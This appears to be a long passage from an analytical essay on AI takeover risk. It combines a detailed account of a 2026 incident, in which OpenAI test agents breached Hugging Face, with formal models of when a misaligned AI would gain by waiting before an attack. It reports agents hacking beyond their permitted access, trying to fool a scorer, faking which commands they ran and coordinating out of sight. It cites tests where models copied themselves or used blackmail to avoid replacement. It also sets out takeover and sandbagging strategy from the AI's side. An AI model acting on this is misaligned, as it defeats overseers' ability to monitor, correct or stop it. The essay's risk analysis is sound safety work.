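An analyst can sketch e over time by picking several dates and asking who could stop the AI, without its help, if they began on each date. Stopping it would require switching it off, keeping it off and getting by without it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measurements that would help, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the complexity of new laws. From the point of no return onward, e is zero.

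Suppose that in the five-year case the AI runs in two rented data centres in the first year, and the people who used to do its work are still employed nearby. By the second year most of them have left, and hospitals order their medicines through the AI. In the third year its security software reaches the last big data centre, and at the end of that year people lose the ability to shut the AI down. Reasonable rough values for e might be 70%, 50% and 25% in those three years, and zero afterwards.

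Now suppose that the government bars any AI from guarding the machines it runs on. The government also pays for a second system from an unrelated developer and makes every ministry work without AI for one week a year. The AI still grows more capable, which lowers e, but better tools and regular practice offset this, so e stays at about 70%.

The table combines both curves with the chance that people recognise the danger and join in a response (v × r × c). That chance rises as the signs become more obvious. All the figures are invented, and they are based on the assumption that people who fail in one year can try again the next. This is optimistic, because a failed attempt would warn the AI.

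| Year | People recognise the danger and respond | e as dependence grows | Chance of stopping the AI | e with maintained defences | Chance of stopping the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 70% | 3.5% | 70% | 3.5% |
| 2 | 10% | 50% | 5% | 70% | 7% |
| 3 | 20% | 25% | 5% | 70% | 14% |
| 4 | 40% | 0% | 0% | 70% | 28% |
| 5 | 80% | 0% | 0% | 70% | 56% |
| All five years | | | 13% | | 76% |

With growing dependence, the two years in which people are most likely to act come too late for a response to work. Raising public awareness in those years wouldn't help, but delaying the point of no return would. If e stayed at 25% for one more year, the total would rise from 13% to about 22%, because a response could still work in a year when people are twice as likely to respond.

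The yearly week without AI would also test the estimate of e. A ministry that has to switch the AI back on before the week ends would learn that its e is lower than it thought, while it may still have time to hire people.

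## A worked case: the signs before and after the 2026 attack on Hugging Face

The figures in that table are invented, but the same four estimates can be tried on a real event. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble three times in the preceding seven weeks. The agents weren't attempting a takeover, so these were signs of one only in a loose sense, but they resulted from agents gaining access nobody had given them.

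### What the agents did

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, each a copy of a model working on one task. It meant them to work alone and without internet access. Many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI writes in its technical report on the incident that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the attack. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent, and its agents rarely gave up.

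About 1,200 agents found a way to leave each other messages, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. These counts come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for the AI evaluation group METR with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Within hours of finding each other, the agents worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. But they expected the automated scorer to check how they had got the answer, so they spent the next few days looking for ways to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

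OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers on the first night. Instead they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories.

### Three sightings before the attack

The table lists the occasions when people saw signs. The first three rows rely on OpenAI's own account, because Wijk and colleagues agreed not to examine how the company detected and handled the incident.

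| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who saw it | How they read it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | Agents exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission | One team inside OpenAI | They didn't grasp what it meant for containing the agents | Nothing decisive |
| June 27 | An automated tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network | OpenAI's on-call staff | As part of the ExploitGym test | Traced it to agents using a message board, and advised that the test could go on |
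| July 5 | Heavy agent activity had knocked out a shared service the night before | OpenAI's incident responders | As a security breach that they could repair | Rebuilt the service, closed the known holes and restarted the tests on July 7 |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face | As an attack by an AI agent of unknown origin | Cut off access, told the police and published a notice on July 16 |
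| July 19 | An automated tool flagged odd use of credentials inside OpenAI | OpenAI's security staff | As misbehaviour in a test, and a day later as the attack on Hugging Face | Stopped the test on July 20 and told the public on July 21 |

The weak point before the attack was r, the chance that those who notice something see it as a threat. The chance that somebody notices, v, was less of a problem, since OpenAI noticed something three times in 40 days.

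The on-call staff had some excuse in June, because an alert about hacking is more or less expected during a test of hacking ability. Suppose an ordinary run of the test sets off such an alert half the time, and a run that is out of control does so nine times in ten. The alert should then raise a 1% suspicion that the run is out of control to only about 1.8%. But the staff also found agents exchanging messages when OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that is much harder to explain as part of a normal run.

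The July outage gave OpenAI a better chance, because the responders found that agents had gained administrator-level access. They fixed the flaw that the agents had used but did not ask why agents kept looking for flaws. Rebuilding the service also happened to erase the message board. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI then believed it had solved the problem. Agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart, and on July 8 they set up a new message board.

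The leaders responsible for handling the outage also lacked the earlier hints. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they didn't know that the message board existed or see why communication between agents mattered. One team had seen the board in May and the on-call staff had seen it in June, but nobody put the three sightings together. METR had already published the interpretation the leaders needed. For its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, METR studied the most capable internal models at four AI companies and concluded that agents inside such companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without people knowing.

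This fits the explaining-away argument, but it is weak evidence about how often staff miss such signs. If each of the three sightings had an independent 50% chance of making somebody stop the tests for good, all three would fail to do so one time in eight, which is too often to rule out bad luck. Also, a company that stops a test after the first alert has no attack to report, so outsiders mostly hear about cases in which no alert stopped the test.

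### How the two companies found out

The exposure argument is stronger from July 11 onwards. To get what they wanted, the agents had to enter another organization's systems, and that organization had no reason to think the intrusion was part of a test. Hugging Face caught the attack without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. But Fortune (2026) reports that the agents took about 17,600 actions, most of which led nowhere, and that Hugging Face named the volume of evidence as one of the new difficulties for defenders.

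OpenAI and Hugging Face each held part of the evidence. On July 17, the day after Hugging Face's notice, OpenAI asked, as a worried customer, whether the attack had affected its data. Its staff still didn't suspect their own agents. Two days later, agents breaking into OpenAI's own cloud systems set off an alert, and investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had collected. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel those credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

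So the extra steps exposed the agents, but not until 68 days after the first message on the board and six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. If the agents had stopped on July 13, OpenAI might have taken much longer to find out.

OpenAI could have noticed sooner. It already had automated monitors that read the reasoning its models write out as they work, but it hadn't run them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be somewhat generous, since OpenAI has improved its monitoring with this incident in mind.

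### Incidents that came to light later

Once people started looking, they found more cases. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and announced on July 30 that in three cases its models had left the test environment and intruded on real companies. It blamed a setup mistake at an outside evaluator. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported 19 unsanctioned actions against real targets in 10 of 122 runs. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* includes both disclosures in a timeline. Meta reported a similar case, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

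On September 4, independent researchers published evidence that OpenAI's agents had made roughly 17,000 edits to a little-known German programming wiki in May and June, turning it into another message board. On September 11, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had attacked RubyGems, a software service, about two months before they attacked Hugging Face. It said those agents had been carrying out only "benign tasks".

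The Anthropic cases show how much v depends on whether anyone decides to look. Three intrusions in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000, so people would find few of them by chance. But a deliberate search of existing records found them within weeks. One discovery made others much more likely, which a constant hazard rate doesn't capture. This also supports the exposure argument for a long takeover, provided the AI can't alter the old records.

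The wiki edits suggest the opposite. They were on a public website, yet it took about three months for the public to learn what they were. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI officials had known for weeks by then and kept it quiet. If the responders in early July had known that agents had already taken over an outside website, they would have had a much stronger reason not to restart the tests.

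### Shutting the agents down

Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it could stop the agents without anyone else's agreement. It blocked the test on July 20. By July 23 it had reported shutting down all work that used the research model's family, and on July 25 it stopped all training and use of the model itself. For the narrow purpose of stopping these agents, c and e were both close to 1.

The shutdown was incomplete. On July 29, OpenAI found one more version from the same family still running. Agents had also left working keys behind, and on July 19 agents built on a different model found them and used them to regain administrator access. Switching off one group therefore didn't remove the access it had gained. By then, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Those credentials would clearly have been useful to an AI that wanted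 to stay hidden.

Luck also played some part. Early on July 12, for reasons Wijk and colleagues don't know, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all the main attack coordinators they had identified.

### What companies changed

Preventing similar incidents is a wider problem than stopping one group of agents. The most concrete preventive changes came from the AI companies, which can reverse them.

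OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 26. OpenAI now requires monitoring of models' written reasoning in all training and tests where models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, can use tools. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

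That last rule matters most for r. In June, the on-call staff let the test run because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule they would need a reason to let it continue, so they could act on much weaker suspicion. The rule will be harder to follow after a few months of false alarms, when each pause delays somebody's research.

Anthropic also paused some training for a time, Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune. But competition continued. OpenAI had delayed its next model, GPT-6 Astra, while it reviewed its safety practices, then released it on September 3, eight days after publishing its report on the attack. Irwin describes Astra as much more capable than earlier models but harder to monitor.

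### What people said, and what binds anyone

Many of the other responses were statements. On July 28, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter urging Washington to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI development. In late August, more than 100 companies signed a nonbinding pledge to defend against AI-driven cyberattacks. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI companies must slow the growth of their models' abilities, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed. In a YouGov poll two days later, half of Americans were concerned that AI would end the human race.

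Not all of this resulted from the attack. Before it happened, Anthropic had called for an option to slow or pause development, and President Trump had signed an order setting up voluntary evaluations of new models, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Still, the attack drew far more attention than earlier incidents. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* argues that people had ignored nearly all the would-be warning shots of the previous nine months. One of these was Anthropic's November 2025 report that a Chinese state hacking group had used the company's AI to automate 80–90% of the work in several operations. People chose the targets in those operations, whereas nobody chose the target in the July attack, which also had a named victim and a named company to blame.

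A few responses have legal force or could gain it. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that an advocacy group sued in September for a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI says the suit has no merit. The White House has set up a Super Intelligence Force, which has given leading developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

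Congress quickly proposed laws but hasn't passed any. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, House members unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). On the same day, others proposed the FRONTIER Act, which would require outside audits and incident reports from the largest developers. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but by mid-September none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

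Thirty House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions, and Casar called the reply "insufficient". Stanciuc (2026), in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, reports that Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, sent 16 more and called it reckless that testing had continued after OpenAI detected the behaviour. At a hearing on September 30, which Altman declined to attend, senators disagreed about whether slowing AI would give China the lead.

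The proposals have become stronger since then. When its sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, they wanted uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By December 4 there were three serious bills, including a revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this a remarkable shift. Companies have not consistently pushed for stronger rules, though. A month after Amodei called for a slowdown, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the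 FRONTIER Act.

Four and a half months after the disclosure, most of the changes have been inside companies, where Rohin Shah expected warning shots to have much of their effect. Congress has responded more slowly than governments did to COVID-19 in early 2020, but it is too early to say that it has failed. The case offers some support for the claim that time helps people to organise, because the December bills would do more than the July ones, though nobody has to obey them yet.

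### Cotra's reading: the next signs may be fainter

OpenAI itself calls the incident a "warning shot". Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, thinks it may be the last clear one. A chapter of her interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is titled "The clearest warning shot we might ever get".

She starts from how quickly the misbehaviour grew. Six months earlier, a typical publicly known case was a single agent editing a test so that it would pass. In July, hundreds of agents worked together on projects that outlasted any one of them, and some risked failing their own task to help the rest. She estimates that this was more than halfway from the earlier cases to a full takeover that begins inside an AI company. She thinks that after another jump of that size, agents might try hard to keep a hidden operation running inside one.

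These agents made little effort to hide from people, because only the scorer mattered to them, but some of the techniques they developed would also work on people. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents had made it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. The examples were small and obvious tests, but the investigators can't rule out having missed subtler ones. OpenAI's account is more reassuring. It says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, though the two accounts may refer to different logs. Cotra also worries that companies could play down future incidents, and the silence about the German wiki makes that plausible.

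If Cotra is right, the chance of noticing falls as the AI becomes more dangerous, which is when extra years help least. But her "more than halfway" is a personal impression, and nobody has a scale for measuring it. There is also some evidence against her expectation, since the agents wrote openly about their cheating in their reasoning and showed no apparent interest in altering that reasoning. Monitors that read it should catch similar behaviour for as long as models keep writing it down, and OpenAI now runs these monitors much more widely. Whether v rises or falls from here depends on whether monitoring or models' ability to evade it improves faster, and the early evidence from Astra is not encouraging.

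### The deflationary reading

In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that such talk misdescribes what happened. He describes an agent as a simple program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step and carries it out. He thinks anyone who runs such programs unsupervised for a long time, connected to powerful tools, should expect strange results. He also warns against treating the agents' written reasoning as evidence of plotting. Studies have found that such text doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, and its tone may come from science fiction. Newport blames OpenAI for running the test, and wants companies to stop such experiments and face strict liability for the damage they cause.

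Newport first explained the "swarm" as the routine practice of splitting one task among several programs. He corrected this on September 1, after details in the METR report implied that OpenAI had run many hundreds of separate programs. The correction weakens the most ordinary explanation for the agents' cooperation. He also says OpenAI had reportedly tuned the model to be more cooperative, which makes the messages less surprising.

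His warning about written reasoning has some merit, but the investigators' account doesn't depend only on what the agents wrote. The agents kept attacking for days after they had the correct answers, which makes much more sense if they expected the scorer to check their methods than if they only wanted the answers. One of Newport's readers makes a similar point in the comments, that describing the agents as having goals is useful because it helps people predict what the agents would do in other circumstances.

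Others also got the motive wrong at first. The newsletter Platformer reported that the agents wanted to steal the answers, and corrected this only after the investigation. So even people who took the attack seriously misunderstood it for more than a month.

Newport's reading deserves serious consideration, because some alarming events do have dull causes and his explanation points to a remedy. His explanation also doesn't excuse the missed signs. The Stack likewise says that "more prosaic truths" went overlooked. It stresses that an OpenAI team saw that agents were on the internet without permission and that no decisive action followed. Careless management and misaligned agents both played a part in this case.

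The two readings differ most in what they imply about a year without a similar attack. If 2027 is such a year, Newport could reasonably conclude that companies had become more careful, while Cotra would have to consider that agents had become better at hiding. Counting incidents can't show which of them is right. Companies would learn more by planting known misbehaviour in the logs and checking whether they detect it.

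### How much carries over to a takeover

About ten weeks passed between the first message on the board and OpenAI's discovery, which was too little time for most of the changes that make a slow takeover hard to recognise. No official had time to get used to the agents, no experienced staff retired, and nobody outside OpenAI depended on the agents. The case is therefore more useful for judging the early steps of a takeover inside a laboratory than for judging a takeover that looks like ordinary growth for five years.

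The estimates need adjusting even for those early steps. OpenAI's staff noticed trouble three times with agents that weren't hiding from them, so v would probably be lower for a misaligned AI that was hiding. The value of r could be higher or lower. The same activity would look far more suspicious in a company that uses agents for bookkeeping than it did in a hacking test, but an AI that bought its computing power openly would give people even less reason for alarm.

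The ease of the shutdown is the part of this case least likely to apply to others. OpenAI could switch off the research model on its own authority, and doing so only delayed some research. If a ministry or a hospital had relied on the same model, shutting it down would have been much harder.

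## Working out when a misaligned AI gains by waiting

A misaligned AI planning a takeover would have to choose between acting at once and building up strength for years. The agents that attacked Hugging Face never faced this choice because they weren't planning a takeover. Waiting wouldn't always be better for the AI, because although it would grow stronger, people and other AIs would also have more chances to ruin its plan.

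### The basic rule

Suppose an attempt at time t would succeed with chance p(t), and until then the AI loses its opportunity at a constant hazard rate λ. The chance that it still has the opportunity at time t is e^(−λt), so an AI that plans to attack at time t wins with chance

p(t) × e^(−λt)

A short delay raises the first factor and lowers the second. The product keeps rising as long as

p′/p > λ

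where p′ is the speed at which p grows. In other words, the AI gains by waiting while its chance of success grows faster, in percentage terms, than its opportunity decays. How strong the AI already is doesn't enter into it. If its chance has stalled at 40%, it should attack today, whereas an AI with a 1% chance that doubles every year may do better to wait.

If an AI's chance of success doubles every year, it grows at a rate of about 0.69. If λ is 0.3, which means a 26% chance of losing the opportunity each year, an AI that starts at 1% should wait about 6.6 years, until success is certain. It has only a 14% chance of keeping the opportunity that long, and so a 14% chance of winning, but that is far better than the 1% it would get by attacking at once. If λ is 0.8, which means a 55% chance of losing the opportunity each year, any wait lowers the AI's chance of winning. An AI that planned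 to wait the full 6.6 years would have only a 0.5% chance. Waiting helps only when the yearly chance of losing the opportunity is below 50%, because a yearly doubling exactly offsets a 50% loss.

A real chance of success would probably grow more slowly as the easy gains ran out, rather than doubling steadily until it reached 100%. If p′/p = 0.69 × (1 − p), so that the growth rate falls as p rises, the AI should attack once p reaches 1 − λ/0.69. Starting again from 1%, this gives the following results.

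| λ | When the AI attacks | Chance it lasts that long | Chance the attack succeeds | Overall chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | After 9.2 years | 40% | 86% | 34% |
| 0.3 | After 7.0 years | 12% | 57% | 7% |
| 0.5 | After 5.3 years | 7% | 28% | 2% |
| 0.8 | At once | 100% | 1% | 1% |

So an AI at any real risk of losing its opportunity shouldn't wait for certainty. At λ = 0.5, it attacks knowing that it will probably fail. The wait shrinks as λ rises, to 3.9 years at 0.6 and to zero at about 0.69. The rule assumes that an immediate attack has some chance of success. If physical bottlenecks rule out a fast path, p starts at zero and the AI has to wait however high λ is.

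### What takes the opportunity away

Independent hazard rates add up, so λ is the sum of the rates for every way the AI could lose its chance to take over. Discovery is the obvious one, and the 40% yearly chance used in an earlier example is a hazard rate of 0.51. An AI whose chance of success doubles every year could tolerate only another 0.18 from all other causes, about a 17% chance a year, before attacking immediately became the better option.

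Retraining could end the plan even if nobody suspected anything. One online essay argues that if retraining replaces one strange goal with another, people may not notice the difference, but the change is a disaster by the standards of the old goal. The essay suggests that because developers keep adjusting their AIs, the first AI able to attempt a takeover might try earlier, and with worse odds, than most stories assume.

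Some researchers think an AI could protect its goals by doing whatever training rewards, since training would then have nothing left to correct. Carlsmith isn't convinced by this idea in *Scheming AIs* (2023). He imagines an altruist who agrees to stack bricks in the desert for a million years in return for billions of dollars to give away, while a machine keeps adjusting the altruist's brain to reward good stacking. The altruist might well come out loving bricks and no longer caring about the donations. Carlsmith also cites Katja Grace's point that an AI behaving well so it can make paperclips later earns the same reward as one behaving well so it can make staples. Training therefore does nothing to preserve the paperclip goal, which may drift.

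A partial change in goals fits into the formula as an extra discount. If λ is 0.3 from other causes, and each year of training leaves the AI with goals that are worth only 70% as much by its present standards, the change adds 0.36 to λ, for a total of 0.66. An AI growing at 0.69 still waits, because its growth rate is slightly above that total. At 60%, the total is 0.81 and the AI attacks at once. The discount could be much steeper, because a small difference between two goals may matter enormously once a powerful AI pursues one of them to the limit.

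Replacement by a newer model works more like a deadline than a hazard. With λ at 0.3 and no deadline, the AI that doubles its chances every year does best to wait until success is certain. If it learns that its developer will retire it in 18 months, it does best to attack just before then, when its chance of success is about 2.8%.

A misaligned AI has less reason to act before it is replaced if the newer model has the same goals. *Scheming AIs* describes three yearly generations of a model, of which only the third will be able to escape. The first could keep its goal through its own training and still gain nothing, because a different model gets the chance to escape. To benefit, the first would have to know how to pass its goal on, find a chance to do so under monitoring, and rely on the second to do the same. Alternatively, similar training might happen to give all three similar goals.

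The invented five-year case assumes all this when it gives the AI the same goals throughout. If the developer replaces the model every year, and each successor has a 70% chance of sharing its predecessor's goals, the original goals survive five replacements only 17% of the time. If the chance is 95%, they survive 77% of the time. So anyone judging a slow scenario should ask why later models would have the same goals as the first. *AI 2027* explains this by having Agent-4 design its own successor, but many scenarios offer no explanation.

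In staged tests, models have sometimes reacted to the threat of replacement. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's o1 had a strong goal and found messages saying it would soon be replaced. In about 2% of runs, it tried to copy itself and interfere with the new model. In another test, several models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, tried to blackmail an executive to prevent a shutdown. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates self-preservation only "weakly plausible", because the two studies it relies on used artificial crises and primed the models with explicit goals. Neither study looked for slower behaviour such as gathering resources or hiding abilities. The tests therefore offer some evidence that a deadline can provoke early action, but almost none about whether a model would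 wait.

Other hazards don't depend on the AI's conduct, such as a company going bankrupt, changing its chief executive or dropping a project. The essay on whether an AI can risk waiting offers the guess that these risks are smaller than the risk from retraining, but the AI can do less about them, so they may set a minimum for λ.

The AI also has to estimate all these quantities and act on the result. In the discussion below that essay, one participant expected the first AIs capable of a takeover to be rational only in some respects, so some would attack too early and others would wait too long. Another thought that any AI with more than about a 5% chance of success would reason well. The first participant partly agreed, but doubted that such an AI would reason well about its own future selves, which the decision to wait depends on. If AIs make such mistakes, the first ones people encounter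 will probably be those that attack too early.

### Rival AIs

A model in another online essay puts most of the time pressure on the AI down to other AIs. It assumes, for the sake of argument, that advanced AIs are single-minded maximisers, each of which wants the whole world for its own purpose. An AI that wants red paperclips then has as much to fear from one that wants blue paperclips as it does from people. If there are N such AIs with equal prospects, each wins with chance

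p(t) / N(t)

where p is the chance of defeating humanity and 1/N is the chance of beating the other AIs afterwards. (If newcomers have an advantage over older AIs, or the reverse, N becomes an effective number that grows faster or slower than the real one.) When N grows exponentially, its growth rate plays the same part as λ.

Suppose p starts at 1% and doubles each year, while N starts at 1 and grows by half each year. The AI should wait 6.6 years, when it would be certain to defeat humanity. By then it is one of about 15 AIs, so its chance of winning everything is about 7%. Now suppose it also has a plan that would be ready in three years, when N is about 3.4, but has only a 50% chance of defeating humanity. The AI should prefer this quicker plan, because it gives a chance of about 15% of winning everything. The essay's general conclusion is that AIs with rivals will favour quick plans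 even when they are riskier.

If the two growth rates are reversed, so that N doubles while p grows by half, the AI's prospects get worse every day and it should attack at once. This is true whether its starting chance is 10% or 0.001%. So the AIs that improve most slowly have the most reason to attack early. If most AIs are in this position, the essay predicts a stream of doomed attacks.

An AI might also try to hold its rivals back. In one version of the model, it arranges for another AI to carry out an attack that kills hundreds or thousands of people, so that governments restrict new AI but leave alone existing systems that seem safe. This halves its chance of success but slows the growth in rivals. If it manages this by the third year, its overall chance eventually doubles from 1% to 2%, but by the sixth year there are already too many rivals for this to help. Governments could therefore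 help a misaligned AI if they respond to a warning shot by stopping new models but never examine the ones already in use.

The essay concludes that a slow takeover would look very abnormal, with old versions sabotaging new ones, AIs informing on each other, and attentive people seeing many failed attempts. The arithmetic supports the prediction of many failures for AIs that attack early. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least ten fail before one succeeds is 90%. Patient AIs give much less warning. If each attempt has a 57% chance of success, as in the table above, the chance of seeing even one failure first is only 43%.

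If people discover an AI's plan, they may be able to stop it. In this model, though, adding rivals (raising N) mostly changes which AI wins, and humanity still loses with probability p.

Readers of the essay objected that AIs with different goals needn't fight, because they could merge their goals in proportion to their strength. For instance, two AIs could agree that 70% of the world's paperclips will be red and 30% blue. Another reader found this naive, since two superpowers can't simply sign a contract for permanent peace. A reader also asked whether hidden information and unreliable promises weren't common causes of conflict. The reply was that these are partly a human problem, because people can lie about anything, while AIs might be able to prove what they believe and share their specifications.

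The essay allows for coalitions but predicts that they will collapse. In its example, two AIs that both wait each get a payoff of 50. If one betrays the other by attacking, it gets 51 and its victim gets 10. If both attack, each gets 20. Each AI therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does. But this depends on betrayal yielding one point more than mutual waiting. If it yielded 49 instead of 51, two AIs that trusted each other would have no reason to attack, so the example shows only that a coalition might be unstable.

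The Hugging Face agents cooperated, some of them even though it hurt their own tasks. But they were copies built on closely related models and had little reason for conflict. How visible a slow takeover would be depends a good deal on whether AIs that want different things can make agreements and keep them, and nobody has good evidence yet on whether they can.

### A model that leaves only now or never

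Saklakov's *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) finds no case for waiting. In its model, an AI earns one unit of reward at every step while it runs. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1. At each step, there is a fixed chance that people shut the AI down. The AI can permanently remove this risk by attacking, which always succeeds but deducts a one-off amount C from its reward.

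With γ = 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown at each step, cooperating forever is worth

1 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 50.25

and attacking is worth

0.99 / (1 − 0.99) − C = 99 − C

The AI should therefore attack if the penalty for attacking is below about 48.75 units of reward. For a less patient AI, with γ = 0.9 and a 10% chance of shutdown, the threshold is only about 3.74. With γ = 0.5 and a 50% chance of shutdown, the AI wouldn't attack even if there were no penalty, because it discounts the future too heavily to give up one turn's reward.

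These thresholds leave out the possibility of attacking later, but in this model the omission doesn't matter. Suppose an attack costs 40 and attacking now is worth 59. If the AI cooperates for one step first, it earns 1 unit and then has a 99% chance of being able to make the same attack, discounted by 0.99. Waiting one step is therefore worth 1 + 0.9801 × 59, or about 58.8, which is slightly worse than attacking now. The AI faces the same choice at every step, so each further delay lowers the value again. If the attack costs 50, attacking now is worth 49 and waiting one step is worth about 49.02. Waiting is then better at every step, so the AI never attacks.

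The basic rule gives the same answer. Success is already certain, so p can't grow, and any positive λ makes waiting a mistake for an AI that intends to attack. Saklakov acknowledges in a footnote that the analysis would be more complex if the AI became more capable or attacking took fewer resources over time. Those are the conditions under which we would expect a slow takeover. His model is therefore useful for judging whether an AI has a motive to attack, but of little use for predicting when it would attack.

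Even the AI's motive to attack depends on how likely it is to succeed. Suppose an attack requires no sacrifice but succeeds only with probability p, and failure means permanent shutdown. Attacking is then worth 99p, and the AI should cooperate unless p is above 51%. The same AI that would give up 48 units for a certain victory would turn down an attempt at even odds, even if it had to give up nothing to try.

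Anyone applying these figures to a real system would also need to specify how long a step is. A 1% chance of shutdown per step comes to 11% a year if a step is a month, but 97% a year if it is a day.

### When people have reason to strike first

So far λ has been fixed, but people might act sooner if they expected an attack. Saklakov argues that no stable peace is possible once an AI would lose nothing by attacking, because people who know this will shut it down first. Goldstein derives the same pressure to act first from a standard theory of war in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*

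Goldstein starts from the fact that war destroys resources, so two sides that agree on their chances of winning can always find a split that both prefer to fighting. They may still fight if one side is growing stronger. Suppose people and an AI have 100 units of resources to divide this year and another 100 next year. A war this year would destroy a fifth of each year's resources, and the winner would take the rest. People would have an 80% chance of winning a war this year, but a 30% chance next year.

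Fighting now is worth 0.8 × 160 = 128 units to people. If they keep the peace, the AI can offer them at most this year's 100 units. Next year it has to offer them only what they could expect from a war, 0.3 × 80 = 24, for a total of 124. So people fight, although both sides would be better off with a peaceful split of 150 units for people and 50 for the AI. The AI can't credibly promise that split, because next year it could get 56 units from a war instead of the agreed 50.

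If the shift in power were smaller, and people's chance of winning fell only to 60%, peace could give them as much as 148 units and they would have no reason to fight. Goldstein therefore recommends capping the growth of AI capabilities. He also cites research suggesting that sudden jumps in power are more dangerous than steady growth, because a fast shift leaves the weaker side less time to find allies or reach a settlement. This is a reason to prefer a slow takeoff, whether a takeover would be fast or slow.

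States have sometimes attacked to keep a rival from growing stronger. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from acquiring nuclear weapons, and some scholars think Germany went to war in 1914 partly because it feared Russia's growth. The human motive to act first adds to the hazard an AI faces while it waits. If this motive adds 0.5 to a λ of 0.3, the AI that would have waited 6.6 years should attack immediately. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe the resulting trap, in which both sides may have reason to strike first even if both would rather cooperate. Greater vigilance can therefore push an AI from a slow takeover to a fast one.

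The pressure Goldstein describes depends on people seeing the AI as a rising power. In the five-year case, they see it as successful purchasing software, so they don't launch a preventive attack on it. Rendall and colleagues similarly argue that rival states are less likely to start a preventive war over superintelligence while their officials dismiss it as science fiction. The pressure is therefore weak while people explain the signs away, but it could rise very quickly once they stop.

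An AI may be able to avoid being halted by looking less capable than it is. Mohseni (2026) models this in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*. Suppose people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, and such AIs aren't too common. If a test catches an AI that hides its ability 30% of the time, and being allowed to continue is worth 10 units to the AI, then it can expect to gain 7 units by hiding. It is better off hiding whenever doing so sets it back by less than that. Tests then reveal nothing about capability. Well-meaning AIs that value continuing have the same incentive, so catching an AI hiding its ability doesn't prove that it is misaligned. Mohseni recommends that people not base the decision to halt an AI on its capability alone.

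A promise that the AI couldn't later break would remove much of the motive to strike first. But the mechanism that enforces the promise would have to bind an AI that may one day be smart enough to get around it. Mohseni argues that people should build such mechanisms while they can still halt the AI, because later they would have to bargain for them from a weaker position.

### Why an AI might never attack

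The formula p(t) × e^(−λt) assumes that the AI gets nothing unless it takes over, which is nearly true for some goals. *Scheming AIs* gives the example of an AI that values every additional paperclip equally and could make 10^70 of them after a takeover, but only a dozen before its developer catches and modifies it. For this AI, almost any chance of success would justify attempting a takeover. If the AI only wants at least one paperclip to exist, a dozen is nearly as good as 10^70, and a takeover would add little except backup paperclips and more computers to check the count.

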